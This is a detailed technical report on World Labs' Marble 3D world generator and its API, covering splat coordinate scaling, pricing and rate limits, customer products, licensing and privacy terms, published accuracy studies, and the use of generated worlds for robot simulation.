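The coordinates in a Marble splat file are in arbitrary units, so a distance of 2 might be one metre in one world and three in another. The two numbers in the finished-world record correct this. According to World Labs' instructions, the developer multiplies every splat's centre by metric_scale_factor, then subtracts ground_plane_offset from the vertical coordinate, y, to put the ground at zero:

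(x, y, z) in metres = (scale × x, scale × y − offset, scale × z)

World Labs' example values are 1.23 for the scale and 0.42 for the offset. Suppose a splat on a kitchen counter has the raw coordinates (2, −0.4, 3). Its metric position is (2.46, −0.912, 3.69). Because y points downwards in the raw files, the negative value means that the counter is 91 cm above the floor. Many 3D programs expect y to point upwards and would show the kitchen upside down, so the developer must then reverse the signs of y and z, which gives (2.46, 0.912, −3.69).

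The sizes of the splats need the same multiplication, but not the offset. If a developer scales only the centres, the splats spread apart without growing, and gaps can open between them. In formats that store sizes as logarithms, the developer must instead add the logarithm of the scale factor. With a factor of 1.23, a splat 0.05 units long should become 0.0615 metres long, but multiplying its logarithm by 1.23 would shrink it to about 0.025 metres.

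Files exported from the app may not need the corrections that the API's files do. In December 2025 the app switched its default to coordinates with the vertical axis pointing up, and since January 2026 its exports have also been "roughly scaled and grounded". A program that applies the API's corrections to one of these exports could scale it twice and turn it upside down.

In NVIDIA's tutorial, the user sets the scale by eye, placing a cube with one-metre sides next to the cabinets and enlarging the kitchen until it looks right, which takes a factor of about 2. This comparison is still a useful check on the API's numbers. A single scale factor enlarges everything equally, so it cannot fix a scene where the stove is the right size but the doorway is too small.

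### What the files leave out

A version 2 SPZ file stores only each splat's position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. The finished-world record adds the caption and the two scale values. Its semantics_metadata field contains only those two values and, despite its name, does not identify the objects in the scene.

#### Separate objects

The caption might mention mushrooms, but nothing in the files identifies which splats belong to which mushroom. A developer therefore has to do extra work before a player can pick one up in a game. Selecting a mushroom on the screen is difficult because each pixel blends many splats, as *MeshSplatting* points out, and some of them may belong to the log behind it. Even if the right splats are selected, removing them can leave a hole, because Marble may never have generated the ground underneath.

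*WorldGen* (2025) presents a rival system that builds scenes from separate objects, which are easier to edit, move and replace. The paper argues that Marble is less suitable for large, interactive worlds in standard game engines. The comparison is narrow, since the researchers gave Marble a picture of their own medieval village. But the point about separate objects doesn't depend on how well Marble copied the village.

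#### Moving parts

A cupboard door in a Marble kitchen is a patch of colour in front of a solid surface. The files don't specify a hinge or how far the door can swing, and they contain no reliable interior behind it. Water and leaves also stay still, because each splat has one position and no record of movement.

Developers can combine a static Marble world with objects from other sources. In a kitchen demonstration in World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025), Marble supplied the room, while the microwave, pan, boxes and robot were imported. The researchers wanted to add working doors and drawers, among other things, in later experiments. Games can use the same approach. One of World Labs' open-source examples puts animated characters and flying projectiles into a tavern made of splats, and uses the collider mesh to stop them at the walls.

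#### Materials that respond to light

The colour stored in a splat file combines the material with the light falling on it, so a white wall at sunset and an orange wall at noon can have the same colour. Spherical harmonics change that colour when the viewer moves, but not when someone switches on a lamp. A developer who wants to show a sunny kitchen at night can darken all the splats, but the patch of sunlight on the floor will remain, though dimmer.

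Realistic relighting needs more information than splats contain. *GraftRay* (2026), which describes a method for inserting new objects into splat scenes, lists what is missing: the direction each splat's surface faces, its underlying colour without lighting, its roughness and how metallic it is. The method estimates these by drawing the scene from several positions, running an image model on the pictures and transferring the results back to the splats. A wrong estimate could make a painted cupboard shine like steel. World Labs now lists new ways to light splats and convert them into meshes among the tools for its later model, Atlas.

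#### Mass and friction

The collider mesh stops a robot's wheel at the floor, but it does not show whether the floor is carpet or wet tile, or how much a chair weighs. By default, a simulator can treat the whole kitchen as one immovable block, which is good enough for testing whether a robot can find its way to the fridge. To test whether the robot can push a chair aside, the developer would first have to separate the chair from the room, then give it a weight, a centre of gravity and a level of friction.

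Measuring a real room doesn't fully solve this either. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) notes that the weight and friction of real objects may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways simple models miss. For that work, the company combines several modelling techniques and checks the simulated objects against the behaviour of the real ones. A world made from a text prompt has no real objects to check against, so the developer has to choose plausible values.

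## What does it take to build a product on the API, and who has done so?

A developer can start with $5, the smallest purchase World Labs accepts. That buys 6,250 credits, enough for 27 draft worlds from text or three standard ones.

### Prices

World Labs charged these prices per world in July 2026, at 1,250 credits to the dollar:

| Input | Draft | Standard (Marble 1.0 or 1.1) | Marble 1.1 Plus |
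|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 150 ($0.12) | 1,500 ($1.20) | 1,500–3,000 ($1.20–$2.40) |
| Text or one image | 230 ($0.18) | 1,580 ($1.26) | 1,580–3,080 ($1.26–$2.46) |
| Several images or video | 250 ($0.20) | 1,600 ($1.28) | 1,600–3,100 ($1.28–$2.48) |

An undated version of World Labs' price list has the same rates. A standard world from text costs almost exactly what a subscriber to the Marble app's $95 plan pays per world after using the whole monthly allowance. Smaller subscriptions cost more per world. The app's $20 plan includes 20,000 credits, according to World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing*, so the same world costs $1.58. Subscribers can't pay for API requests with app credits, though, because World Labs keeps the two accounts separate even when they share an email address.

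The price of a Marble 1.1 Plus world depends on how much space the model adds, so the customer learns it only when the job finishes. Up to June 25, 2026, successful requests had a median cost of $1.28, a mean of $1.71 and a maximum of $2.48. The mean is the better figure for a budget, because a thousand requests at that average would cost about $1,714, while a budget based on the median would allow only $1,280. The record of a successful job includes its final cost, which the developer's program can log.

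A high-quality mesh costs 3,500 credits ($2.80), more than twice as much as the standard world it comes from. That price covers both versions of the mesh. Requesting the same mesh again is free, and so are PLY files.

Customers pay in advance, but they can still receive a bill later. When a request arrives, World Labs checks only whether the balance is above a low threshold, not whether it covers the request. If a customer with 1,000 credits passes that check and orders a standard world from text, the balance falls to minus 580. World Labs then charges 46 cents at the end of the monthly billing period. Turning off automatic refills doesn't prevent this, so a developer who wants a firm spending cap has to build it into the product. World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) give a different rule, under which the API rejects calls when the balance is too low.

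World Labs' pages also conflict on how long credits last. The price list gives no expiry date for API credits, but the terms set a limit of one year unless an order form or the pricing page for the Marble app (not the API) provides otherwise. It is safer to buy no more than a year's supply.

### A budget for five scenes

Suppose a small game studio needs five scenes. It makes 40 drafts from text, picks the best five, regenerates them with the standard model, and requests a high-quality mesh of each.

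| Step | Number | Credits each | Total credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from text | 40 | 230 | 9,200 | $7.36 |
| Standard worlds from text | 5 | 1,580 | 7,900 | $6.32 |
| High-quality meshes | 5 | 3,500 | 17,500 | $14.00 |
| Total | | | 34,600 | $27.68 |

Meshes take up half the budget. If the studio shows the splats to players and only needs solid floors and walls, it can use the collider meshes that come with the worlds, and the total drops to $13.68. Making 40 standard worlds and keeping five would cost $50.56 before any meshes. Using Marble 1.1 Plus for the five final worlds would raise the full budget to about $29.36 at the average price for text, or $33.68 if every scene reached its maximum size.

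Drafts only save money if the final worlds resemble them. Scenario advises users to choose a draft and then repeat its prompt and seed with a full model, which it says will produce the same world in more detail. It demonstrated this by giving all three current models the same picture of a science-fiction hangar and the same seed. But the picture already fixed much of the scene, so this was an easier test than repeating a world from text. Instead of relying on the seed, the studio can submit each chosen draft's panorama to the standard model. This also saves 80 credits per world, which lowers the original budget to $27.36.

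The default limits are about three new worlds a minute and 60 an hour. The studio can start three drafts immediately and three more each minute, so the last of the 40 starts after 13 minutes. World Labs estimates that a draft from text takes about 50 seconds in the app, so all 40 should be ready in about 14 minutes. The five standard worlds take another six or seven minutes, not counting the time someone spends choosing them.

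The meshes take much longer and can need up to an hour each. World Labs limits Marble app users to four an hour. If the API has the same limit, the fifth mesh can't start until an hour after the first, and the whole job could take about 2 hours 20 minutes. Without that limit, it would take up to about 1 hour 20 minutes.

### Rate limits

In June 2026, World Labs' documentation limited customers to about six new worlds a minute, with no hourly limit. By July, World Labs had halved that to about three a minute and added a limit of 60 an hour, so the most a customer could start in an hour fell from about 360 to 60. World Labs says the limits protect capacity and keep the service available to everyone, but it doesn't explain the change.

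The hourly limit makes little difference to the studio, which starts only 45 worlds. It matters more to the robotics team, which wants 200 kitchens overnight. In June the team could have started them all in just over half an hour. Under the July limits the last kitchen starts after about three hours, which is still within the night. The same delay would be a bigger problem for a shopping website with 200 visitors who all want a room at lunchtime. Creating more API keys won't help because the limits apply to the whole account.

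Approved accounts can start up to about 30 standard worlds or 90 drafts a minute, though World Labs doesn't guarantee that it will have the capacity. To apply for approval, a customer tells World Labs which models it will use, how many worlds it expects to start per minute and per hour, whether the traffic will be steady or come in bursts, and what the product is for.

When a customer exceeds a limit, the API returns a 429 error and doesn't start the job. The program should wait longer before each retry and add some random variation to the wait. Otherwise, all the waiting requests could arrive at once and exceed the limit again.

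### Building and running the software

Existing code can handle much of the connection to the API. TanStack's *World Generation* documents a free programming library with a function that takes a model name and a description, sends the request, waits for the result and returns links to the world. TanStack calls the feature experimental. A developer can tell the function not to wait, but the library can't resume the job later, so the developer would have to write code that repeatedly checks whether the world is ready.

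The first link leads to the world's page on the Marble site, which TanStack tells developers not to embed in their own websites. TanStack's example app downloads an SPZ file and draws it with Spark, or shows a thumbnail and a link when there are no splat files. World Labs therefore supplies the world, but the customer has to build or adapt the viewer, the controls and a library of saved worlds.

The customer also depends on World Labs to keep the service running. Under the terms, World Labs can change its prices immediately, alter or withdraw the service, set deadlines for moving to new versions of the API, and close accounts without cause. It has no obligation to keep a customer's worlds after an account closes, so a product that relies on them needs its own copies of the files.

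### Film

Most film tools that use Marble produce flat pictures. The user moves through a 3D scene to find a good camera position, takes a still and continues working on it.

The image-making service OpenArt added a Marble feature early in 2026. World Labs' *OpenArt Worlds* (2026) describes how a user starts with a photograph, painting or generated image. After a few minutes, the user can explore the scene, frame and capture a shot, then add characters, objects or atmospheric effects by describing them. World Labs generates the scene, and OpenArt built the camera controls, capture tool and editing features. OpenArt saves each world permanently, so a user who made a café can return a month later and photograph it from behind the counter.

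The café should stay the same from shot to shot because every picture shows the same set of splats. The characters may vary because OpenArt adds them to each captured picture, not to the 3D scene. For example, a woman at the window may have a slightly different coat in the next shot. World Labs describes placing characters directly in the scene as OpenArt's next major step.

Preview, a workspace for filmmakers, does a similar job. A director supplies an image, explores the resulting world to find camera angles, and captures 4K stills. World Labs reports that filmmakers compare this to being on a real set, but doesn't name any of them or describe any film made with it.

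Martini, another visual tool, offers World Labs' worlds alongside other companies' image and video generators. The user supplies a picture or a short description to generate a world, captures stills of it from any angle and passes them to models such as Flux, Sora 2 or Kling 3. Martini keeps the world inside its own workspace and doesn't let users export it as splats, but Scenario lets them export both splats and meshes.

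Marble's weaknesses matter less in flat pictures. If the back of the café's counter is smeared, the director can point the camera elsewhere. It also doesn't matter that the cupboards are hollow or that information about weight and friction is missing.

Escape.ai, a platform for experimental and AI-made films, built a prototype that lets viewers walk around a 3D world based on a film while the film plays on a screen inside it. World Labs' *Turning 2D Cinema into 3D Worlds* (2025) describes how it works. A filmmaker uploads a film, and Escape.ai's software picks out important frames and sends them to Marble, which returns splats within minutes. Escape.ai then loads the splats into PlayCanvas, a system for making 3D browser games, and adds sound and the ability for several people to visit together.

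The prototype predates the public API by at least ten weeks, so Escape.ai must have had early access. It also took more work than simply uploading a film, because staff from both companies worked with the artist Francesca Fini to tune the results. World Labs and Escape.ai still listed full-length films and moving characters as future work. When the API launched in January, World Labs wrote that Escape.ai used it to turn films into 3D environments, but didn't say how many films or viewers there were.

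### Architecture and interiors

Fenestra is a web-based tool for architects and interior designers. A designer starts with a sketch or generated image, and Fenestra uses Marble to turn it into a 3D scene that the designer and client can walk through, even from different cities. World Labs presents this as a way to explore a concept before anyone draws a floor plan. Clients can look around and ask about areas that an ordinary rendering, which shows only the view the designer chose, would leave out.

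But Marble may have made up that corner, so a client could approve a window that the designer never planned. World Labs also warns in its terms that generated worlds may not have accurate dimensions. Fenestra's worlds seem better suited to discussing mood and materials than to checking whether a sofa will fit.

World Labs' announcement also names Interior AI, which shows consumers designs for rooms, and xFigura, where professional designers use a visual canvas to connect steps such as image generation. The announcement gives each about half a sentence and doesn't describe what an Interior AI user uploads or receives.

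### How much people use these tools

World Labs is the main source for all these customers except Martini and Scenario, which describe their own products. World Labs' case study of Escape.ai quotes Kris Michael, an executive there, but he was a partner in the project and had reason to praise it.

OpenArt Worlds is the product with the most published figures. World Labs reports that posts on X about the launch got 7.3 million views, 4,100 likes and 1,600 reposts, and that influencer campaigns brought another 12 million views. These numbers measure publicity. World Labs also says OpenArt's users were making "thousands of worlds every week", which is a better measure of use, but it doesn't give the exact number, the number of users or the share who came back.

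Even so, the claim gives a sense of scale. A thousand standard worlds from single images would cost $1,264 at list price. The current default limit allows about 10,000 worlds a week, which might cover OpenArt's total if its users spread their requests evenly, but probably not a surge in requests after a launch. World Labs hasn't disclosed what OpenArt pays or what limits apply to OpenArt. No independent figures appear to exist for how many people use any of these integrations.

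### Who owns the worlds

Under World Labs' terms, which took effect the day the API launched, paying customers own the worlds they generate and can sell, change and publish them. This includes customers who have bought API credits. Free users of the Marble app get only a non-commercial licence, and upgrading later doesn't give them ownership of worlds they have already made. The terms give every paid Marble plan commercial rights, including the $20 plan, but World Labs' billing guide lists those rights only from the $35 plan upwards.

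API customers can pass rights on to their own users, so an architect who makes a world in Fenestra has to check Fenestra's terms as well as World Labs'. If the rights a customer grants conflict with those World Labs keeps, World Labs' rights take priority.

Customers own their world files, subject to conditions. They may not remove watermarks, and they must credit World Labs if it makes a reasonable request. They also may not keep API responses for longer than the documentation allows. It is unclear how this limit applies to the world files, which products such as OpenArt store permanently.

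The terms also forbid customers from using the service to build competing products or AI models, or for "competitive analysis or benchmarking". The latter restriction may discourage independent tests, such as a researcher's published comparison of Marble with a rival.

World Labs limits its liability in most cases to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For the studio that spent $27.68, the limit would be $100. Customers also agree to cover World Labs' losses from claims about what they upload or distribute.

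### Training and privacy

By default, World Labs may train its models on everything customers upload and generate, and may also use this material in marketing. Paying customers can opt out through their account page, but opting out only affects future use, and World Labs doesn't have to remove their material from models it has already trained. Free users can't withdraw their permission, except where the law provides otherwise.

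The company that runs a product built on the API holds the account. If a furniture shop's customers upload photographs of their bedrooms, the shop presumably decides for all of them whether the photographs can be used for training. Customers who have never heard of World Labs won't know to look for an opt-out.

Worlds made through the API are private by default. In World Labs' specification, public access and access by ID are both turned off, and no other readers are permitted. The developer can change these settings in the request. They control who can open a world on World Labs' service, but the choice about training is separate, so a private world can still be used for training.

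World Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers people's likenesses in uploaded pictures and the measurements the company's software may take from them. World Labs can keep material used for training longer than other personal information, and can share personal information as part of a merger or sale.

### Refused content

World Labs' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans depictions of sex acts, the exploitation of children, harassment, unauthorised impersonation and interference with elections, among other things. Some rules restrict what people do with the service rather than what a scene shows. The weapons rule, for example, covers making, using and selling illegal weapons, so a fantasy castle with an armoury appears to be allowed.

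When World Labs refuses a prompt or picture, the API returns error 400, as it does for several other requests that fail immediately. The reply doesn't specify the cause, according to World Labs' troubleshooting guide. Developers therefore can't reliably tell users whether to choose a different picture or upload the same one again. The reply does include a number that World Labs' support staff can use to trace the failure.

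Customers can appeal by email if World Labs removes their content or suspends their account. World Labs assigns each appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision and aims to review it within 14 business days, which would be a long wait for a company whose whole product depends on the API.

### Other people's films and homes

In Escape.ai's process, filmmakers upload their own work, but the same process would accept a film that belongs to someone else. World Labs' terms require customers to have the necessary rights to anything they upload and to make sure that the results don't infringe anyone else's rights. API customers have the same responsibility when they distribute worlds or pass rights to other people. A platform that lets the public upload films therefore takes on a risk whenever a user submits a scene from someone else's film. World Labs lets copyright owners request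 removals and may close the accounts of repeat infringers. The terms don't specify when a 3D world based on a film's scenery infringes the film's copyright, and World Labs accepts no responsibility for such claims.

World Labs relies on general rules to cover photographs of private places. Customers may not violate anyone's privacy rights, carry out unlawful surveillance or handle personal information illegally. These rules would cover a stalker who builds a walkable copy of someone's flat. They are less clear on ordinary cases. For example, whether a guest may photograph a rented holiday home and publish the resulting 3D world depends on local law.

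The published home would also mix real rooms with invented ones. Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford University, distinguishes tools that add depth within a photograph's frame from those that continue the scene beyond it. It argues that the second kind has very different implications for trust, even though the results look similar. Its main example is Google's Genie 3, but Marble also continues a scene beyond the frame. World Labs requires users to disclose AI-generated content when people might think a human made it. A viewer would learn from that disclosure that AI made the holiday home's 3D scene, but not which of its rooms exist.

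## How accurate and complete are the generated worlds?

If someone photographs a living room from the doorway and sends the picture to the World API, Marble should reproduce the sofa and window shown in the photograph. It has to invent the wall behind the camera, so that wall can only be judged on whether it is plausible. The room should also still look right when the viewer walks to the window and turns around. A world can do well on one of these points and badly on another, so each needs its own test.

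Published tests suggest that Marble's scenes look good near the starting point, get worse further away and don't always match the input closely. But this evidence is limited, because only one of the tests includes scores from human judges and most of the others come from companies promoting rival systems.

### Comparing a world with its photograph

The simplest way to check the sofa is to draw the finished world from the original camera position and compare the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measured in decibels:

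PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have. MSE, the mean squared error, is the squared difference between matching pixels, averaged over the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, MAX is 1, so an MSE of 0.01 gives 10 log₁₀(100) = 20 dB, and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB. At 20 dB a typical pixel is wrong by about 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, and at 30 dB by about 0.03.

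A high score from the original camera position is weak evidence that a world is accurate, because a flat print of the photograph hung in front of the camera would score perfectly. A harder test uses real pictures that the system never received. In *From Video to Digital Twin*, Mohapatra (2026) ran such a test on a television tour of a food bank warehouse in Texas. Mohapatra held back every eighth usable frame, fitted Gaussian splats to the rest, and rendered the scene from the positions of the missing frames. In one aisle, the average PSNR fell from 21.2 dB with 64 input frames to 17.3 dB with eight, which means about 2.4 times the squared error.

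Those scores are for ordinary splat fitting, not for Marble. Mohapatra also tried World Labs' newer Atlas API, but both requests for new views failed, so the study has no score for World Labs' generated views. It does show that eight pictures, the most that Marble's reconstruction mode accepts, capture little of a real place.

### Judging the parts that Marble makes up

Calculating PSNR requires a real image of the same view, which often doesn't exist. In the warehouse video, the presenters walked with the camera, hiding the same part of the aisle in nearly every frame. Mohapatra added two processing steps that turned the streaks and dark fragments behind the presenters into a soft blur. The aisle looked better, but the steps lowered its PSNR by 2.5 dB because they slightly damaged the visible parts. PSNR couldn't measure any improvement behind the presenters because no frame showed that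 area.

Even when a real picture exists for comparison, PSNR can rank the worse result higher. Suppose an unseen living-room wall is equally likely to be pale, with a brightness of 0.9, or dark, with a brightness of 0.3. A model that picks one at random is exactly right half the time and has a squared error of 0.36 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.18, or 7.4 dB. A model that always predicts 0.6 is never right, but its squared error is always 0.09, which gives it a higher score of 10.5 dB. When the unseen area contains furniture, the same kind of averaging produces a blur, which scores better than a sharp, believable room that is wrong.

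Researchers therefore often have people or models rate the pictures. Some models estimate how good a picture looks. Others compare its content with the input, which can show whether a generated wall suits the rest of the room even though it matches no particular wall.

Automatic ratings don't always match people's preferences. In *HY-World 2.0*, Tencent compared several versions of the model that generates new views for its own system. The version that scored highest on all three automatic measures of picture quality got 60.6% in the user study. Tencent chose another version, which got 64.4%.

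### Measuring the scene from further away

Researchers can test whether a room gets worse as the viewer moves by repeating these comparisons from positions further and further from the start. *GSExplorer* (2026) does something similar with a benchmark called WorldScore, reporting results after one extension of a scene and again after three, which can reveal faults that build up with distance. Among other things, WorldScore measures whether the 3D structure and style stay consistent and whether the camera follows the user's directions. The comparison does not include Marble.

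A picture can also look right while the shapes behind it are wrong. Tencent checked shapes by comparing generated 3D points with points reconstructed from many real photographs. Precision is the share of generated points that lie close to a reconstructed point, and recall is the share of reconstructed points that the generated scene covers. In the living room, an invented armchair would lower precision, and a missing one would lower recall. Given single pictures of real places, Tencent's own model reached 44% precision and 41% recall on one set of scenes. These figures would be more useful to a robotics team than any rating of Marble's pictures, but Tencent did not include Marble in this test.

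### Twenty people rate six Marble rooms

*WorldAct* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the only study that gives human scores for Marble. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, used Marble to generate six indoor scenes, including kitchens, restrooms and storage rooms. Twenty participants rated pictures of the scenes, and of single objects taken from them, on a scale from 1 to 5. They weren't told which pictures showed Marble's originals and which showed the researchers' modified versions.

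| What participants rated | Overall quality | Complete surfaces | Clean boundaries | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Marble scenes | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| Objects taken from those scenes | 2.49 | 2.58 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| The same objects after regeneration | 3.75 | 3.93 | 3.95 | 3.37 |

The scenes rate much higher than the objects in them. A jar on a shelf can look fine from the middle of a kitchen, but its missing back shows once someone lifts it out of the scene. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave lower ratings overall to matched pictures from the same six scenes, but its ratings showed the same gap, with 3.04 for the scenes and 1.78 for the objects.

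Hu and colleagues were presenting a tool that splits a finished scene into separate objects and rebuilds them, so they had a reason to show that the original objects were poor. They don't sell a rival world generator, and they had no reason to overstate the quality of the scenes. Some of the objects' low scores may also come from cutting them out of the scene, which can leave ragged edges.

The study included no pictures of real rooms and asked for no ratings of another company's scenes, so it isn't clear whether 4.41 is a good score. Participants also didn't judge how well a scene matched its prompt or photograph, and the six scenes were all indoors, so the results are weak evidence about streets or landscapes. The researchers didn't name the Marble version they used. They consulted World Labs' page on Marble on March 7, 2026, before version 1.1 came out, which suggests but doesn't prove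 that they used 1.0.

Hu and colleagues also report an automatic picture-quality score of 0.334 for the six Marble scenes and 0.392 for four HY-World 2.0 scenes. The scenes were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two systems.

### What rival developers found

#### Departures from the input

Tencent compared its system with the version of Marble 1.0 available on March 30, 2026, giving both the same panoramas in one test and the same ordinary photographs in another. *HY-World 2.0* reports that Marble "usually deviates from the input guidance", including in areas that the input clearly shows.

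The panorama test matters most because a supplied panorama replaces Marble's first stage, so any change to the sofa must come from the second. If Tencent is right, even a full panorama of the living room doesn't guarantee that Marble will faithfully reproduce the parts shown. However, Tencent published only pictures for this comparison, with no scores for Marble, so readers can't tell how typical the examples are. Tencent also described the two systems' splat scenes as comparable in quality in the photograph test.

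*ABot-3DWorld 0* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival system from the Chinese mapping service AMAP. The researchers found the widest gap between their system and Marble when the input was a set of photographs or a casual video. In their main example, both systems received five views of one space. They wrote that Marble "seems to discard the original geometric and photometric evidence" and invents more as a result. This would make sense if Marble's second stage works only from a panorama, which World Labs hasn't confirmed or denied.

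A simpler explanation may be the settings. Sun and colleagues used each system's defaults and don't mention Marble's reconstruction mode, which is meant for copying a real room. If that mode was off, Marble had more freedom to invent than the system it was compared with, which copies faithfully.

Sun and colleagues credited Marble with high picture quality and strong indoor scenes, but said its coverage of whole cities was limited. They generated worlds with Marble but left it out of their table of scores, which compares their system only with Tencent's. They don't explain why. World Labs bans the use of its service for benchmarking, which may be part of the reason, though the ban would also seem to cover the pictures they published.

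#### Blur and gaps at a distance

In late 2025, researchers at Meta gave Marble a central view of their own medieval village. *WorldGen* reports that quality was good near that view but declined about three to five metres away. None of the other papers gives a distance, and this one comes from a single outdoor scene. A viewer might never notice the decline in a living room four metres across, but in a village it may begin before the next house.

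*WorldClaw* (2026), another Tencent paper, also used a medieval village. Its researchers compared four ground-level views from each of six systems, including their own, and adapted the wording of the prompt for each system. They praised the detail in Marble's individual views but found incomplete or distorted shapes farther away. Very close up, they saw separate splats and unstable surfaces. They also found that Marble's village was mostly buildings and vegetation, with few other kinds of object. They don't say which version of Marble they used.

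The other two comparisons also found that quality falls with distance. Tencent's earlier paper describes severe blurring and missing shapes after large changes of viewpoint, for example in fences, cars and furniture. Sun and colleagues found blind spots, blurred fine detail and distorted shapes, but they found the same faults in Tencent's system. All these researchers had a rival system to promote and chose their own examples. Still, four papers from three companies describe much the same weakness, and World Labs has a tool for repairing poor areas, so it is probably real. Nobody has measured how severe it is in a typical Marble world.

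### Why quality falls away from the centre

*SphericalDreamer* (2026), which describes a method for joining several panoramas, argues that systems built on a single panorama restrict the viewer to a small area around its centre. When Tencent tested its own system by fitting splats using only the panorama, the scene had large holes. Adding generated views from nearby positions removed most of the holes, but the sides and backs of a car, a cabin and an arcade machine stayed incomplete until the camera also circled them. World Labs hasn't published Marble's method.

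The worlds' detail is also limited. Marble's panoramas are 2,560 pixels wide, so one pixel covers about a centimetre of a bookcase four metres from the camera. If the viewer walks to within half a metre of the bookcase, that centimetre is about 19 pixels wide on a 1,920-pixel screen showing a 90-degree view. The panorama is too coarse to show the books' titles, and the books will look smeared up close unless Marble adds finer detail in its second stage.

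### Known weak spots

World Labs acknowledges in its documentation that parts of a generated world can be poor. Its guides for the Marble app include one for Expand, a tool for "improving low fidelity regions of your world". The list of API pages includes no equivalent call, so a developer who finds a blurred corner would probably have to fix it by hand in the app or generate the world again.

Small lettering also tends to come out as vague, text-like shapes, according to Scenario's guide, so a shop sign or book spine may be unreadable. Scenario can't merge photographs of unrelated places into one coherent world, which suggests that its multi-image option uses Marble's reconstruction mode.

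Hands-on accounts add little about accuracy. *Dream machine* (2026), by a practitioner who had used a test version of Marble since October 2025, is favourable. It repeats a claim that Sony Pictures worked 40 times faster with Marble than with older virtual production methods, but doesn't show how closely a set matched its design. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the app's launch, mentions early users' reports of photorealistic copies of real places, but doesn't compare any of the copies with the originals.

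### Whether the newer versions are better

Rubloff reported that World Labs released Marble 1.1 to improve output quality and 1.1 Plus to make larger worlds. Better quality could reduce the blur, and larger worlds could give the viewer more room to walk. Neither description includes a closer match to the customer's photograph, although a poor match was one of Tencent's main complaints about 1.0.

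No published study appears to have tested either version by name. *ABot-3DWorld 0* and *WorldClaw* came out in July and August 2026, months after the April release, so they may have used 1.1. If so, the upgrade did not fix the faults at a distance. A fair test would give 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 Plus the same photographs of real rooms, then compare each world with photographs taken one, two and four metres from the starting point. It would need many rooms so that one unusually good or bad result could not decide the outcome.

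World Labs gives no benchmark scores for Marble in its documentation or in its launch posts for Marble and the World API, although it is well placed to run such a test. A customer can run a small version for a few dollars by photographing a room from several positions, submitting only the first photo, and comparing the generated world with the others.

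## Can robots be trained and tested in generated worlds?

A robot that learns to set a table in one dining room may fail in another, where the table is darker and the light comes from a different side, so engineers need to train and test it in many rooms. Generated worlds can supply some of this variety. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms partly in variations of Marble scenes. The arms succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts in unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 22 of 60 after training only on real examples. Marble supplied the rooms but not the objects that the robots handled.

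### Why robots practise in simulation

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's next movement from its camera images and joint positions. Many policies learn by copying demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly, often by a person steering the robot. Others learn by trial and error. Both methods are slow on a real robot because someone has to return the objects to their starting positions after every attempt.

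A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. It can reset a scene instantly and run many copies at once, but someone has to build the scene first. Abhishek Joshi, a robotics researcher who tried Marble for a World Labs case study, compared it with building scenes by hand, which can take weeks for one good environment.

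A policy that works in the simulator may fail on the real robot. The real cup might be shinier, the counter a centimetre higher or the cloth stiffer. Researchers call these differences the sim-to-real gap.

### From a photograph to a test scene

Suppose a team wants to test whether a robot arm can put a cup on a plate in the team's kitchen. The team photographs the kitchen with a 360-degree camera and sends the panorama to Marble, or sends a written description if any kitchen will do. Marble returns splats for the robot's simulated cameras and a collider mesh that keeps the arm from passing through the counter.

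The team then loads both into Isaac Sim, MuJoCo or RoboSuite, the simulators that World Labs lists. RoboSuite is a collection of robot models and tasks that runs on MuJoCo. Isaac Sim reads scenes in the USD format, so the team must convert the splats first. NVIDIA provides a free tool for this, which needs a Linux computer with an NVIDIA graphics card.

Joshi's kitchen demonstration used MuJoCo and RoboSuite to simulate movement and contact. He then exported the motion to Blender, a 3D graphics program, and rendered it with the splats. This was enough for a robot steered by a person, but a policy that relies on cameras needs images of the splats while the robot is moving.

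Next, the team sets the scale and aligns the simulated kitchen with the real one. Lu and colleagues used printed markers to match the positions of the camera, robot and work surface. They also had to smooth the simulated surface, because Marble's collision mesh was rough. Their software found the largest flat area and moved the mesh towards a fitted plane until its height varied by no more than a centimetre. Without this step, a simulated cup might tip over on a bump that the real counter doesn't have.

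The cup must be a separate object, with its own mass and friction, because everything in Marble's mesh is fixed in place. The cup's collision shape also needs checking. *I2CD* (2026), which presents a method for making collision shapes, reports that simulators accept almost any mesh but silently replace the shapes of hollow or dented moving objects with simpler ones. A cup's replacement shape may be solid, so a spoon dropped into the cup would land on top.

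Finally, the team adds the robot, defines success (for example, the cup is standing on the plate after 30 seconds) and runs the test with the cup in different starting positions. NVIDIA's simpler example ends with the user driving a wheeled robot around a kitchen with the keyboard. NVIDIA says that whole process takes hours.

### The Lightwheel demonstrations

Lightwheel, which makes simulated objects and tests for robots, tried this workflow with World Labs before the API launched. World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025) describes how the companies turned a single 360-degree picture or a few casual photographs into a Marble world, added Lightwheel's objects, and ran robots in Isaac Sim. They wanted to supply many test rooms for RoboFinals, Lightwheel's system for comparing robot policies.

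The companies wanted "digital cousins" of real rooms. A digital twin copies one kitchen as exactly as possible, while a digital cousin keeps a believable kitchen layout and changes the details. Digital cousins suit Marble because it has to generate whatever the camera missed.

World Labs writes that Marble cut the time to create an environment from weeks to minutes. This seems to count only the time to create the room, since adding objects, robots and tasks takes longer. The post doesn't include the number of worlds, success rates or a comparison with a real robot. The case study with Joshi and another researcher, Hang Yin, lists "improved sim-to-real transfer" among its results, but describes only simulated robots.

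### Real robots trained with Marble scenes

Lu and colleagues tested real robots. They work at Peking University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Lightwheel, so the study isn't fully independent of World Labs' partners. They cite the Marble app rather than the World API, but both use the same model.

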